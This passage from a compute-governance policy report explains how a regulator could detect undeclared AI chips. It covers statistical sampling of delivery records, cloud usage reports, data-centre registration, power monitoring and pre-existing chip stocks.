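The first assumption matters most because no sample from the delivery records, however large, can include undeclared chips that are missing from those records. A sample from the developer's own declaration has the same weakness. In the simpler of Scher and Thiergart's two approaches, inspectors visit reported data centres and look for a random sample of the expected chips. This is a good way to discover that declared chips are no longer there, but it doesn't show whether the developer declared all its chips.

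The institute also has to know which deliveries to sample. If the makers delivered a total of 10 million chips to all their customers and the institute couldn't tell which ones reached the developer, the subsidiary's 20,000 would be 0.2% of them. The institute would need to trace about 1,500 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the subsidiary's.

Undeclared chips are likely to be together, perhaps in one subsidiary's building. This doesn't affect the calculation if the institute picks individual chips at random from the full delivery list. But inspectors may prefer to pick a few sites and check many chips at each. If all the undeclared chips are at one of ten sites and inspectors visit three, they have a 30% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check. Checking 29 chips from each site's deliveries (290 in total) would give a 95% chance of finding an omission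 that affected 10% of the chips at any one site.

An unreliable check requires a larger sample. If inspectors recognise only 80% of the undeclared chips they examine, they need to sample 36 chips instead of 29, or 373 instead of 299. Checking serial numbers alone may not be reliable enough. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors alleged that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and suggest that attestation from a powered-on chip is a stronger check than its label.

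### How many false alarms to expect

Ordinary replacements will cause some mismatches. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, the example developer would replace about 1,100 of its 250,000 chips a year. If nobody updated the records for a year, a random sample of 299 chips would have a 74% chance of including at least one replacement. A single mismatch therefore justifies asking for the repair record, but not accusing the developer of hiding chips.

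Delivery delays can create much larger gaps. A fleet that reaches 250,000 chips after growing steadily at 2.5 times a year will have gained about 18,000 in the last 30 days. If chips take a month to appear in the operator's inventory, the gap will be almost as large as the subsidiary's entire fleet, even if the operator is hiding nothing. The institute should look for the missing serial numbers in the next inventory, because a chip that is still "in transit" three months later needs an explanation other than delivery delay.

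The lists may also describe the hardware differently. A maker might record each GPU while the operator records only servers or racks, a level of detail that CoreWeave's lenders were prepared to accept. To compare the lists, the institute would need a table showing which chips are in which server.

### What cloud providers can report

When the developer rents 30,000 chips, the chipmaker's records show only that the provider has them, so the institute needs the provider to report who used the chips and for how long. Providers already collect much of this for billing, and Ansari rates using those records as currently deployable. But one provider's records don't show what a customer rents elsewhere or which chips it owns.

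Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which the provider estimates each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their speed and their running time, as for a single training run. The result depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If the rented chips are H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 of them perform about 9.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. At 50%, the total is 1.17 × 10^26, above California's threshold. The provider can check the total against its bill for 64.8 million chip-hours, but it can't tell from the bill which utilisation figure is right, or whether the customer did one large training run or many smaller jobs. The institute can still use the bill to judge whether the developer had enough compute for an undeclared run and, if so, has good reason to ask how the developer used the chips.

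Customer-identification rules would help the institute combine reports from several providers. These rules can require a provider to verify its customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. If the developer and its affiliates rent 10,000 chips from each of three providers, no provider sees the full 30,000. If each report included the registration number of the customer's ultimate parent, the institute could add up the chips rented by companies with the same parent.

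Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. Reporting separately to the institute would be safer, since providers compete for the same customers. The institute would have to avoid counting chips twice when one provider rents capacity from another. Customer identification can fail if a customer is secretly acting for somebody else, so it should supplement the usage records.

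### Registering data centres, counting chips and measuring power

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many ways to locate compute. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. The lead times cover both design and implementation.

| Check | Feasibility | Lead time | What it could reveal |
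|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips, owners and locations | High | Under 1 year | Conflicts with delivery records |
| Register data centres that could later house AI chips | High | Under 1 year | Other places to inspect |
| Check chip identities and counts on site | High | Under 1 year | Extra or missing chips at a known site |
| Monitor what enters and leaves a data centre | High | Under 2 years | Chips that arrive or leave without a report |
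| Compare a site's power use with its declared chips | Medium | 1–2 years | A large number of extra chips |
| Search power-grid data for unknown sites | Medium | Under 1 year | Large undeclared data centres |
| Keep chain-of-custody records | Medium | 1–3 years | Where a chip dropped out of the records |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings, which they made assuming political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. An ordinary regulator would probably take longer.

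They suggest that data-centre registration might begin at 1 megawatt (MW) of power use, enough for about 1,000 H100s. This threshold would cover many sites with no AI chips, since they estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of data centres are that large. An inspector could then return to a registered site if its power use rose or its address appeared in a delivery record.

Power data can also show that a known site has more chips than its operator declared. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts each, so a site with 60,000 should draw about 78 MW when they are all busy. But an inspector whose estimate is uncertain by 10% could miss about 6,000 extra chips. The estimate is harder to make if the site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025)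 suggest putting sensors near the chips and comparing their readings with the declared work. This could reveal chips using more power than that work needs, but it requires much more access than reading the building's electricity meter.

Power data is less useful for finding unknown sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that power and satellite searches become much weaker below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. In one small test it cites, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed every one below it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents can fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside.

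Larger sites can cause false alarms, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories, like data centres, use a lot of power all day. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that none has become a secret data centre. Ansari found no published false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use, so a suspicious reading should lead to further questions before any penalty.

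### Secrecy and cost

The three lists would reveal commercial secrets, as a fully public chip registry would, so the companies should send them to the institute and not to one another. The institute could tell each company only about mismatches in its own records. Cloud providers can also count chip-hours without looking at a customer's data or code. Sastry and colleagues suggest protecting individuals by tracking only particular chips or large volumes.

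Comparing the records electronically should take little work once the companies use the same format, so the institute could do it every month. An annual check would probably find the omission too late, because the subsidiary's 20,000 chips, if they are as fast as H100s, could complete a training run the size of Llama 3 405B in about 55 days.

Inspections cost more and disrupt the data centre, so inspectors should concentrate on unexplained mismatches and make some random visits. For exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheaper option, requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American government office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. An institute could make similar requests using serial numbers from the makers' records. Avellar and Grunewald also propose accrediting private auditors, since BIS has too few resources to do all the checking.

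### Chips sold before the records begin

Delivery records that start today would miss the example developer's original 100,000 chips, so 40% of its fleet would still be unchecked after a year.

Scher and colleagues would ask chip makers and distributors for several years of past sales records. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold each year and nobody retired any chips, three years of records would cover the chips that provide about 94% of it. The chips left out would make up more than 6% of all chips, because older chips are slower. Resales would also make the records less reliable for identifying who has each chip now.

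Public information can fill some of the gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. They think researchers could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out secret data centres, though the missing chips aren't necessarily in them.

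The institute could give owners a short period to declare older chips without a penalty for not having declared them earlier. It should also protect employees who report undeclared hardware, since the people who install and repair chips may know about sites that don't appear in any sales record.
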